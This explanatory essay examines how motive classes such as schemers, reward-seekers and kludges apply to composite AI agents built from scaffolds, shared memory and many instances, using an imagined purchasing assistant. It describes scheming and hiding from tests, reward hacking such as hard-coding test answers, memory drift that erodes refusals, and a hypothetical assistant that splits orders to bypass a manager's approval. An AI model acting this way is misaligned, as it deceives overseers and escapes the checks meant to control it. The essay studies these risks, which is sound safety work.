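# Motivations of composite AI systems built from scaffolds, memory and many model instances

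## Composite AI systems and the classes of motive proposed for trained models

A composite AI system combines a trained neural network with other parts, such as written instructions, tools, stored notes and other running copies of the same network. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several classes of motive that training might give a network. It might do a task for the task's own sake, for the reward that training attaches to good work, or as a way to gain power later. Here, a network's "motive" is a description of the outcomes its actions aim at, used to predict what it will do. The term doesn't imply that the network has feelings or an internal part that resembles a wish. Researchers developed these classes for single networks, but many systems now in use are composite.

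### The parts of a composite system

An imaginary bicycle maker leaves its routine buying to a purchasing assistant. The assistant runs on one model, a trained network identified by its weights (the billions of numbers set by training). The bicycle maker rents access to the model from a developer and never alters the weights. On a working day, several instances of the model run. Each instance is a running copy with its own context, the text currently available to it. Two instances with identical weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ.

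At seven each morning the scaffold starts the first instance. The scaffold is ordinary software, with no learning in it, that supplies prompts and tools and decides what runs next. A prompt is a written instruction that the scaffold places in an instance's context. A tool is a function, such as a price search, that an instance can call by writing a request in a set form. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The first instance, the orchestrator, reads the day's purchase requests and divides the work among subagents, which are instances that each do one narrow job. Two of the subagents are workers; one collects quotes from suppliers and the other drafts orders. The third, the reviewer, checks each draft against the firm's rules, such as the rule that any order above 5,000 euros needs a human manager's signature. When a draft passes, the scaffold sends it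 off.

The instances end each evening and their contexts disappear, but a notes file remains. This file is the assistant's persistent memory, meaning text or data that outlasts one instance and that later instances read. Each day's instances read the file and amend it. One entry might record that a spoke supplier delivers late. If a worker instance wrote that entry in March, it can still affect an order in June, after that instance has ended and the developer has perhaps replaced the model.

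Real products have the same parts. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for software developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as several language-model instances with separate contexts, coordinated by code. It focuses on systems in which an orchestrator directs subagents. One reason to divide the work is to keep each context short. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent needs a fact from a buyer's order history. A subagent reads the history, which runs to more than 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, which is all the support agent sees. However, information is also lost at each handover, and coordination takes tokens of its own. Anthropic reports an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer in which the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.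 A common failure of reviewer agents is to approve the whole after running one or two tests and seeing them pass.

Shared memory is also available commercially. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stored in a file system, where several agents can use one store with different access rights. Anthropic then added a feature called "dreaming", which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and curates the memories. At the bicycle maker, a process that was not one of the day's instances would regularly revise the notes file.

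### Four classes of trained model

The proposed motives come from training, particularly reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, some process gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Many different motives could lead a model to score well, and Carlsmith (2023) sorted them into four classes in *Scheming AIs*.

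Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model may come to want gold coins. Carlsmith calls such a model a training saint and describes it as pursuing the specified goal, meaning whatever training in fact rewards. If the developer sets up the scoring badly, this goal can differ from the one the developer intended. Alternatively, the model may come to want gold objects in general, because coins were the only gold objects it met in training. This misgeneralised model behaves like the saint until gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, when it goes for the cupcakes and the saint still goes for the coins.

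Neither of these models aims at the scoring itself. A model that does, and that understands how its training works, is playing what Carlsmith calls the training game. A reward-seeker values a high score on the current episode for its own sake. A schemer values something else, which extends beyond the episode, and scores well because it expects good scores to bring power later, to itself or to other AI systems. It may reason, for example, that training will not change its goals as long as its scores are high. Carlsmith compares the classes to engineers who make widgets. The saint tries to build the widget that the company wants, while the misgeneralised model has a slightly different widget in mind that also pleases the assessors. The reward-seeker wants a good performance review for its own sake, and the schemer resembles someone who wants the review because it will help them get something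 else later.

The line between reward-seekers and schemers depends on what an episode is. Roughly, it is the stretch of activity over which training scores a model and adjusts its weights. Carlsmith defines its end more exactly, as the point after which a model could ignore all consequences of its actions without being penalised in training. A model that wants as much reward as possible over all time, and behaves well now to secure it, therefore counts as a schemer. An episode also need not match the work of one instance. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, an episode is best understood as a set of actions that share a reward. If a developer trained a whole purchasing team on one score for the day's buying, the work of all its instances would form a single episode. If the developer scored the reviewer separately, the reviewer's work would form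 its own episode.

Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25 per cent for the probability that a model would be a schemer if it were goal-directed, somewhat above human level, aware of its situation, and trained with ordinary methods on long and varied real-world tasks. His main reason for concern is that almost any long-term goal would give a model reason to scheme, whereas the other motives that fit good training performance are much more specific. He weighed this against the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A schemer has to keep working out whether good behaviour still serves its goal and whether it has a chance to defect, which may hurt its performance enough for training to select against scheming.

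### Which motives training would keep

That dispute is about selection, and Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, made selection the basis of the whole classification. His unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences its actions. A pattern can be as small as a disposition to grab rubbish when rubbish is near. Its influence is the degree to which the model's actions depend on it. As one illustrative measure Mallen suggests removing the pattern and comparing the action probabilities before and after:

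influence = KL(model without the pattern ‖ model as it is)

A motivation is a pattern that favours actions which, as far as the model can tell, lead to some outcome X. A pattern is selected when its influence grows. The central claim is that training tends to leave a model with the patterns whose behaviour caused them to be selected. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

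To work out which patterns these are, Mallen draws a causal graph for a coding model in training. A pattern leads the model to write certain code. The code passes some number of test cases and gets a score from a reward model, a second network that rates outputs. Reward is the sum of the two. Because the algorithm strengthens whatever patterns produced highly rewarded actions, reward leads to influence in deployment, the period when people put the model to real use. Influence in deployment leads on to long-term power, and power to whatever long-term outcome the model may care about. On one line:

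code → tests passed + reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → long-term goal

A motive's place on this chain largely determines how well it does under selection, so its success can be estimated without predicting the actions it would lead to. Mallen finds three families of motives that can do as well as possible under selection.

Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment itself or at something just before it on the chain. Reward-seekers are the best-known members of the family, but Redwood Research lists others. A model might care only about how strongly training reinforces its present action. In reinforcement learning that quantity is the return, the sum of later rewards with more distant ones discounted:

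Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode, in which case seeking the return on an action and seeking reward on the episode produce the same behaviour. If there are several rewards during the episode, the behaviours can differ. Another kind of fitness-seeker wants to be the model doing the work in deployment and will give up reward to achieve that.

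Schemers want an outcome that influence in deployment would help bring about. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs power to make them. To gain that power it needs influence in deployment, and to gain that influence it first needs reward. This definition overlaps heavily with Carlsmith's.

Kludges are bundles of narrower motives aimed at points earlier on the chain. A motive to pass correct test cases would not earn the maximum score by itself, because a model scores higher if it also passes the erroneous tests and gets a high score from the reward model. Several such motives in the right proportions can together earn the maximum. Some may be active only in certain contexts. Mallen cites an experimental model at Anthropic that was motivated to cheat the scoring when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. He thinks kludges have a weakness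 because every new kind of training task may call for a new motive, while a fitness-seeker or a schemer can work out what scores well. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, though, one motive for each may be enough.

The three families do not include the motives that developers intend. Where the scoring is flawed, a model that does what its users ask will sometimes score lower than one that exploits the flaw, and training then selects against it. Mallen allows that intended motives could survive, because training never optimises a model completely and much of a current model's behaviour still comes from its earlier training on human text. Anthropic gives that earlier training more weight in its persona selection model, in which a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. The order of events in training may also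 matter. A model caught cheating early may never try that cheat again, even in a subtler form that would have been rewarded, and Mallen concedes that his graph would predict little if such accidents dominate.

### Why the classes matter after training

Training scores cannot distinguish the best-scoring versions of the three families, because each does whatever training rewards most. Suppose the developer trained the purchasing model on simulated buying, awarding points for money saved and for a reward model's rating of its written reports. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a suitable kludge would all save money and write reports that the reward model rates highly. At the bicycle maker, where nobody awards points, the kludge may keep haggling and polishing reports much as before. The reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict, but Mallen thinks it may well act as if it were still in training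 and do well at whatever someone might check. The schemer, now deployed as it wanted, would seek lasting power, perhaps starting with supplier accounts that no one watches.

Developers can try to separate the classes before that stage with an honest test, in which they openly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept if it believes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will retrain it afterwards. A schemer may do better by declining and staying hidden, as may a fitness-seeker that wants to be deployed. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep training away the visible reward-seekers may be selecting for models like these, which are harder to detect. Carlsmith points out that a reward-seeker whose episode lasts less than six months has no reason to support a seizure of power that is at least six months away, and might expose other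 systems that were planning one if doing so earned it reward.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), the typical schemer has one goal that all its instances share, whereas each reward-seeking instance cares about the reward for its own actions and would readily report another instance. At the bicycle maker, a reward-seeking reviewer would flag a worker's misconduct if flagging were rewarded, while a scheming reviewer might let it through. The paper also finds that current models routinely hard-code expected test answers or play down problems in their work, and that this misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

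These classes were all drawn up for a trained network, but the purchasing assistant consists of more than its network. Each of its instances has a component motive, which is what that instance is trying to bring about given its weights and context. The assistant as a whole may also have a system-level goal, an outcome it steers towards and still reaches by another route when something blocks the usual one. Suppose that by autumn the manager no longer gets anything to sign, because large orders now go out as several orders of under 5,000 euros. When the firm forbids split orders to a single supplier, the assistant spreads them over three. One instance may be trying to keep the manager out of the way. Or a worker may be following a note that small orders arrive sooner, while the reviewer checks each order separately against the limit and finds nothing wrong. In the second case, would it make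 sense to call the assistant a schemer, a fitness-seeker or a kludge, and can it pursue a goal that none of its instances has?

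## What the classes assume about the thing being classified

Carlsmith and Mallen both say what their classes are for, and neither had a system like the bicycle maker's purchasing assistant in mind. Mallen uses "AI" to mean "a set of model weights". Carlsmith grants that the most important systems may turn out to be more like "language model agents", programs built around a language model, than like single models. He thinks his discussion still covers such agents to the extent that they are trained "end-to-end", as a whole, rather than assembled from separately trained parts. The purchasing assistant doesn't meet that condition, because a developer trained its model and the firm added the prompts, the scaffold and the notes file afterwards.

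Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, argues that a scaffolded agent isn't a schemer in Carlsmith's sense just because it gathers power, protects itself and deceives humans about its aims, though people often call such an agent one. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense plays the training game, and what a scaffold does with a model after training isn't part of that game. Likewise, a very specific prompt might make a model act like a ruthless paperclip maximiser, but if that behaviour never appeared in training, it can't have gamed training. Scaffolded agents can still be dangerous. Järviniemi cites the AI researcher Alex Turner, who seems to find scheming unlikely but is "worried about people turning AIs into agentic systems using scaffolding and other tricks" and then giving those systems large projects.

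The assistant could therefore be dangerous without belonging to the most feared class. Whether any of the classes fits it depends on whether four assumptions hold: that what training scores is also what has the motive; that the same weights carry the same motive in different contexts; that there is a definite episode, so that "beyond the episode" has a meaning; and that the part of the system that is aware of training is also the part that plans to exploit it.

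### What training scores and what has the motive

Training scored the model behind the bicycle maker's assistant on tasks the developer chose, but it never scored the orchestrator, workers, reviewer and notes file working together. The classes explain a motive by the scores that favoured it. They may well explain what each instance is trying to do, but if the assistant as a whole steers orders away from the manager, they have no score for the whole system that could explain it.

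Some developers do score whole teams. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes how it trained a model to divide work among subagents running in parallel. The reward for an attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the team's final result. The other two reward the orchestrator for starting subagents and for the subtasks they complete, and their coefficients, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training. The whole team earns the reward, but training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents' weights are frozen, and their output is treated as part of the orchestrator's environment. Moonshot's reason is that a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent worked well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. If a developer trained a purchasing team this way, the team's score would shape only the orchestrator's motives.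 The reviewer would be part of the orchestrator's environment, like a supplier's website, and the orchestrator could learn to work around either.

The classes still apply to such an orchestrator. Moonshot added the reward for completed subtasks to prevent a familiar kind of exploit, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the work usefully. It is harder to know which part of a given product was shaped by training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists eight units to which a developer can attach reward or credit, from a single token to the whole team. Of the 84 works in the survey, 23 attach it to an individual agent, 8 to an orchestrator and 2 to single messages. Zhang found no public statement on whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their coding agents to work as teams.

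End-to-end training, Carlsmith's condition, would bring score and motive back together. If the developer scored the day's buying as a whole and adjusted the weights behind every instance, it would make sense to ask whether the trained team was a saint or a reward-seeker. But even then training would leave the scaffold alone. Zhang writes the arrangement as

π_θ(· | o) = LLM_θ(· | harness(o))

Here o is what happens in the outside world, harness(o) is the prompt the scaffold makes from it, and π_θ is the resulting policy, the rule the system uses to pick its actions. Training changes only the weights, θ. A firm that later swaps the scaffold gets, in practice, a different policy. So the assumption holds for single instances and for teams that keep the scaffold they trained with, but not for an assistant that a firm has put together from parts.

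### Motives that depend on the context

If a model's motives depended only on its weights, the firm could test the model once and know what it would pursue as orchestrator, worker and reviewer. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise a similar assumption, which they call "scaffold-generalization". In many safety tests, testers describe a situation to a bare model in a few lines, ask what it would do, and treat the answer as a guide to its behaviour inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that an agent receives far longer and messier inputs, can take more actions, interacts with its surroundings and processes information differently. They concede that whether the answers predict behaviour inside a scaffold is still an open empirical question.

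The largest test so far gives the assumption some support. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in results, against 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. Two of the scaffolds, one of them a multi-agent design, changed average safety by less than two percentage points. The third, which split each question into pieces for separate workers, lowered average safety by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may have little to do with motives, because splitting the questions hid the multiple-choice options from the workers, and changing a question's format alone moved scores by 5 to 20 points.

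But the averages hide large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the scaffold that split questions made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly reports that one scaffold raised a Claude model's score for supporting verification from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A bicycle maker that changed models but kept its scaffold could not assume the scaffold would have the same effect.

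Notes can also change behaviour, even when each note is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from ordinary tasks and then gave them harmful requests, keeping the weights fixed. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful requests without notes and 51 per cent with them. To check whether the longer prompt caused the increase, the researchers removed the notes and padded the instructions to the same length, and the rate was 38 per cent. They think the notes caused the increase because they all described how to get things done and none described when to stop. Similarly, after five months of notes on getting orders through, a purchasing worker might place an odd order that it would have refused at the start.

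Mallen's scheme can accommodate much of this. His kludges already include motives active only in some contexts, and he thinks people are too quick to assume that a schemer has the same long-term goal in every context. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemed for animal welfare in some experimental settings and for long-run harmlessness in others. On this view, the weights contain dispositions to pursue particular goals in particular contexts, and the scaffold and notes determine which become active. That weakens the assumption without overturning it. The firm would need to know the contexts as well as the weights, and the contexts keep changing. Redwood Research warns against treating a model's motives at the start of deployment as a guide to its motives later.

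### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith expects people, even with single models, to confuse what a developer calls an episode, such as one game of chess, with the period over which training actually puts pressure on the model, which can differ. In his example, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the developer calls each day an episode, training with policy gradients, a standard method, teaches simple agents to take the point. Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90 per cent of the time, although it was set to ignore rewards from later days.

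A notes file gives today's instance just this kind of choice. Writing a careful entry costs effort now and helps only later instances. Whether the help falls within the episode depends on details of training that a customer never sees. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), some sessions write to a memory and others answer questions from it. A writing session receives

R_mem = 0.5 · r_tool + average score of the answers

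where r_tool rewards valid use of the memory tools. The writer thus earns reward for what other sessions achieve with its notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) similarly describes training steps that cover up to five chunks of conversation and can run across the boundary between sessions. The web-search agent in *Traverse* (2026) also saves notes when its context fills up and then starts afresh, but training treats each stretch as a separate sample and updates the model only on the last one. Notes from earlier stretches earn no direct credit.

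Suppose a worker writes an entry in March that will speed up an order in June. The entry could be a sign of diligence or of a longer-term aim, depending on how the developer trained the model. If training used scores that spanned multiple sessions, the worker may be doing what earned reward within an episode. If training resembled the *Traverse* recipe, the episode ended at or near the reset, so a worker that cares about June has an aim that extends beyond the episode.

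There may be no training once the assistant is in use. Redwood Research finds it unclear what a reward-seeker would then pursue, and argues that the danger it poses depends heavily on how large it believes its episode is. An orchestrator that believes its episode covers the whole year's buying has more use for an elaborate plot than a worker that believes its episode is one price quote. The group therefore suggests giving such models small tasks, although this makes them work together less well. A model's episode is thus still a fact about its training, though often only the developer can establish it. The assistant as a whole never had an episode, so a goal that belongs only to the whole assistant can't be classified as within or beyond one.

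### Awareness and plan in different places

To scheme, a model has to combine an understanding of its training with a goal beyond the episode and a plan that links the two. A single network can do this in a single context. In the purchasing assistant, these pieces might be split among several instances. The orchestrator reads an email saying that the developer will train its next model on this month's logs. A worker has noticed that long reports get good ratings. Another worker has a goal that extends years ahead, but sees only supplier prices. None of the three could work out that writing long reports is a way to gain power.

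The notes file can undo that separation. If all three instances write down what they know, the next morning's orchestrator reads everything in one context and can draw the conclusion itself. It may not even need all that information. Carlsmith suggests that a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, its goals are probably best served by performing well for now. He also expects assistants with access to email and the internet to learn a lot about their own situation unless developers work to prevent it. Dividing the work makes a plan harder to form, but shared memory removes much of that difficulty. The assumption holds wherever the pieces can be combined in one context, as long as there is still some training to game. Here there is, but only because the developer uses the firm's logs.

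It is also unclear whose future the plan would serve. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, discusses this problem in relation to shutdown. If all instances of a model share their goals, ending one conversation does little to set those goals back. If each instance or swarm has its own goals, ending one conversation may set them back a great deal. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they resist shutdown, but that will not help if the goals belong to something other than the weights. The purchasing assistant's notes file may outlast both the instances and the weights, so a plan to protect a goal might be a plan to protect an entry in that file.

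### Prompts and notes that last because they work

Mallen's model is the most promising one to extend, because it rests on selection in general. He says readers can add other selection pressures to his graph, and mentions persistent memory and shared context, through which patterns might spread much as in human cultural evolution. He sketches one possible graph for this and calls the subject quite speculative.

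Selection of this kind already happens. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of raising a score: adjusting weights, picking the best of several outputs, and revising a lasting prompt or memory. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt contained vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. The effect of revising text is also hard to limit. Choosing the best of n outputs can shift behaviour by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mallen also uses to measure influence. Limiting a prompt's length gives no such guarantee, because a single line can change behaviour a great deal.

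Memory adds a feedback loop when an agent stores well-rated behaviour, retrieves it in similar situations and turns it into a general strategy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this "memory misevolution". In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent distil strategies from its own work over three rounds. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, with no change to the weights. In a separate test, they gave leading models invented records of past cases and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of the test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had received good feedback before over what the user or the business needed. One medical agent advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

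Much of Mallen's framework fits these cases. A note can serve as a cognitive pattern, and its influence is easier to measure than a circuit's because anyone can delete the note and compare the system's actions with and without it, much as Zhao and colleagues did. The end of the causal chain needs a specified date, because a note that has influence in March may have lost it by June.

The fit is poorer for motives. The note "small orders arrive sooner" favours no action until an instance that wants early delivery reads it, so selection among notes may change what instances believe without changing their aims. Reinforcement learning also strengthens patterns by a fixed rule, whereas instances with their own motives keep or delete notes according to how useful they judge them. Calling the whole assistant a kludge would rule out very little, because Mallen accepts that his definition of a motivation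 is broad enough to describe any behaviour as a bundle of context-dependent motives.

The idea that selection can favour an outcome that nothing in the system represents does carry over. Wahi makes this point about flawed scores, which a system can exploit just by keeping whatever scores well. Suppose that large orders at the bicycle maker arrive late mainly because they wait three days for the manager's signature. A worker happens to split an order for wheels, the wheels come early, and the worker records that small orders arrive sooner. The entry is true, and later instances keep it because it goes on working. They want only prompt delivery, but splitting orders achieves this by bypassing the manager.

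## Where a goal can sit: weights, prompts, memory and shared files

The note "small orders arrive sooner" describes deliveries. Suppose the bicycle maker's notes file also contains the entry "Brandt is our main supplier", where Brandt is one of five firms that sell spokes. The assistant could treat this entry as a record of past purchases or as an instruction to keep buying from Brandt. The wording fits both, so a test for goals has to look at what the assistant does with the entry.

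### When a stored sentence works as a goal

A stored item is a candidate for a goal if it steers action, persists, and changing it alone would change behaviour. An archive of old invoices that no instance opens doesn't steer action. A slogan about quality may stay at the top of the file for years, but it isn't a candidate if the assistant buys the same parts after someone deletes it.

Useful information can pass this test too. If someone deletes the note about small orders, the workers will probably split fewer orders. To separate goals from information, a tester also has to change the circumstances and see which outcome stays the same. The tester could make large orders arrive as fast as small ones. If the workers then stop splitting orders, the note was information that served a goal of prompt delivery. The tester could also make Brandt slower and more expensive than its rivals. If the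 assistant then buys elsewhere, the Brandt entry was evidence about who sells good spokes. If it keeps buying from Brandt, and goes through a wholesaler when Brandt closes its own shop, the entry is functioning as a goal.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, used similar criteria to look for goals inside a model. A goal had to form before the action, be able to lead to different actions in different surroundings, and last while the model carried it out. They gave a 64-layer coding model lists of two to four small programming tasks. They found a representation of the next task in 122 of the model's attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier text into the current computation. When they copied this representation from a Python program into a C++ one, the model wrote the same operation in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time.

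It was harder to explain how the goal lasted. A model of this design uses up a layer each time it passes a state on to a later token. The goal became readable only at about layer 40, which left enough layers for some 24 tokens, yet the model stayed on a task for well over 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task list in its prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works out again what remains. When they made a wider set of attention heads read a different task list, the model switched to the other task about 94 per cent of the time. In these experiments, the lasting copy of the goal was in the text, and the model used its weights to find it and act on it. Because the tasks came from the prompt, the result doesn't rule out goals stored in the weights. Models of this size also didn't reliably keep to a goal when they met an obstacle.

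### A swap test for the purchasing assistant

Suppose 80 of the assistant's last 100 orders for spokes went to Brandt, although all five suppliers offer the same price and delivery time. The firm is about to replace its model and wants to know whether the preference will disappear with the old one. It runs the same 100 purchase requests through four versions of the assistant, pairing the old or the new model with the old notes or a blank file. The prompts, the scaffold and the supplier data stay the same. An assistant with no preference should give Brandt about 20 orders. The table shows four possible sets of results, using invented numbers.

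| Orders to Brandt out of 100 (invented) | Old model, old notes | Old model, blank notes | New model, old notes | New model, blank notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the weights | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Preference in the notes | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Preference needs both | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Either is enough | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If the preference sits in the weights, it disappears with the old model, whatever the notes contain. If it sits in the notes, the new model takes it over on its first day. Where it needs both, the file might contain the entry "stay with our established partner", which only the old model takes to mean Brandt. The interaction, which is the effect of the notes on the old model minus their effect on the new one, picks out the mixed cases:

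interaction = (old model, old notes − old model, blank notes) − (new model, old notes − new model, blank notes)

It is 0 when the preference sits only in the weights or only in the notes, 60 when it needs both, and −60 when either is enough. In the −60 case, a firm that kept its old model and blanked the notes would still count 80 orders and might wrongly conclude that the notes had no effect.

If all four versions send 80 orders to Brandt, the preference probably sits in something the firm didn't swap, such as a line in the orchestrator's prompt, or in a leaning that both models share. The firm can swap the prompt too. Neutral text of the same length, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, would make a fairer comparison than a blank file. The test should also run for more than a day, because the old model with a blank file might send Brandt 20 orders at first, write new entries praising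 Brandt, and be back at 80 within a month. The preference would then be stored in the notes, but because of a tendency in the model's weights to write it there again. To find out whether the preference is a goal, the firm would have to repeat the runs after making Brandt the worse choice.

### Otto's notebook

If the preference turns out to be a goal stored in the notes, does the assistant have that goal, or does it only consult a file that contains one? Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook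 entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. They add a Twin Otto, identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook says 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so comparing the two Ottos is a small swap test in which only the notes differ.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts on matters it covers without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past. The notes file has the first two features, since the assistant's instances read it every day, and it has the third unless the reviewer questions its entries. Past endorsement is more doubtful, because an overnight process that revises the memory may have written an entry that no working instance ever considered. Clark and Chalmers themselves think it debatable whether belief requires this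 feature. Their argument is also about beliefs, and they extend it to desires only in passing, with the example of a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the idea that a tool can be part of a mind by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. They use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, for example, but aren't part of the muscle. In their view, whether a thing is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that a mental process must involve content that doesn't derive from social convention, whereas a sentence in a notebook has its meaning only by convention. They also argue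 that brains process information on different principles from the tools people use.

That last argument rests on evidence about brains and present-day tools, and it applies poorly to the purchasing assistant. An entry from the notes file reaches an instance as text in its context, in the same form as the prompt and the instance's own earlier output. If Sen Sharma and colleagues are right, a model finds its current goal by rereading such text anyway. The requirement about content would still exclude the file. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against the charge of fallacy. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge, but beyond tight coupling they require the system as a whole to take responsibility for what its states mean. An assistant that checked its entries against actual deliveries and corrected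 the false ones might come closer to that standard than one that only added entries.

A swap test measures coupling, which is enough to predict the assistant's purchases without settling this dispute. The objection matters more for deciding where the system ends. A supplier's website also persists and influences orders, but it is part of the assistant's environment because the assistant neither writes it nor relies on it as its own record. A file that both the assistant and outsiders can edit is harder to classify.

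### Agents whose desires are sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, discuss programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files. On their account, a sentence becomes a desire because the program's architecture fixes how the model uses it in planning. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent had a written backstory with goals, a growing stream of memories and a daily plan. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. They are sympathetic to the idea that such agents really have beliefs and desires, but their argument requires only that the agents behave as though they do.

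They think this design makes AI safer, because a developer can write the goal down instead of encoding it in a reward, and anyone can read it. An agent trained with rewards to open chests may keep collecting keys it doesn't need, but a language agent with the written goal of opening chests can work out that spare keys are useless. Carlsmith had earlier estimated the risk of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence at about 10 per cent. In one of their illustrative calculations, the design lowers that estimate to about 0.05 per cent, or to 1.9 per cent with more modest assumptions.

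One objection is that the underlying model may have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model doesn't know its output is driving an agent. They add that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first claim doesn't fit the purchasing assistant, whose orchestrator's prompt lists its tools, its subagents and the notes file. People could also read a plan without recognising it. Few people who read "small orders arrive sooner" would gather that large purchases no longer go to the manager for approval.

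The architecture alone doesn't determine a sentence's role either. Two models can treat the same entry differently, as in the table row where the preference depends on both the entry and the model. To infer an agent's desires from its files, we also need to know its scaffold and model. The argument also assumes that the written goal continues to influence the agent, which researchers have tested.

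### Drift away from a written goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. They made language models manage a simulated investment fund with a written goal, such as maximising profit. News articles and emails then pressed a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, without ever ordering the agent to change course. The main score was

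drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a drift of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every model.

Emphasizing the main goal was not enough to prevent drift when an agent had to pursue a temporary goal first. Most of the models drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. Drift was much lower when the researchers replaced that phase with filler of the same length, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain the effect. Arike and colleagues think the agents were imitating their own earlier actions, though they call part of the evidence only suggestive. They also had their best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their worst, GPT-4o mini, continue each other's transcripts.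 Sonnet, whose investment choices had shown no drift in 240 runs, began to drift, and GPT-4o mini drifted less than before. A large gap between the two remained, so both the weights and the transcript seem to matter, but most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found that models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift on their own over 30 steps. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved still further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the trading experiments. Most of the models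 recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler, so how much drift a model inherits depends a good deal on the setting.

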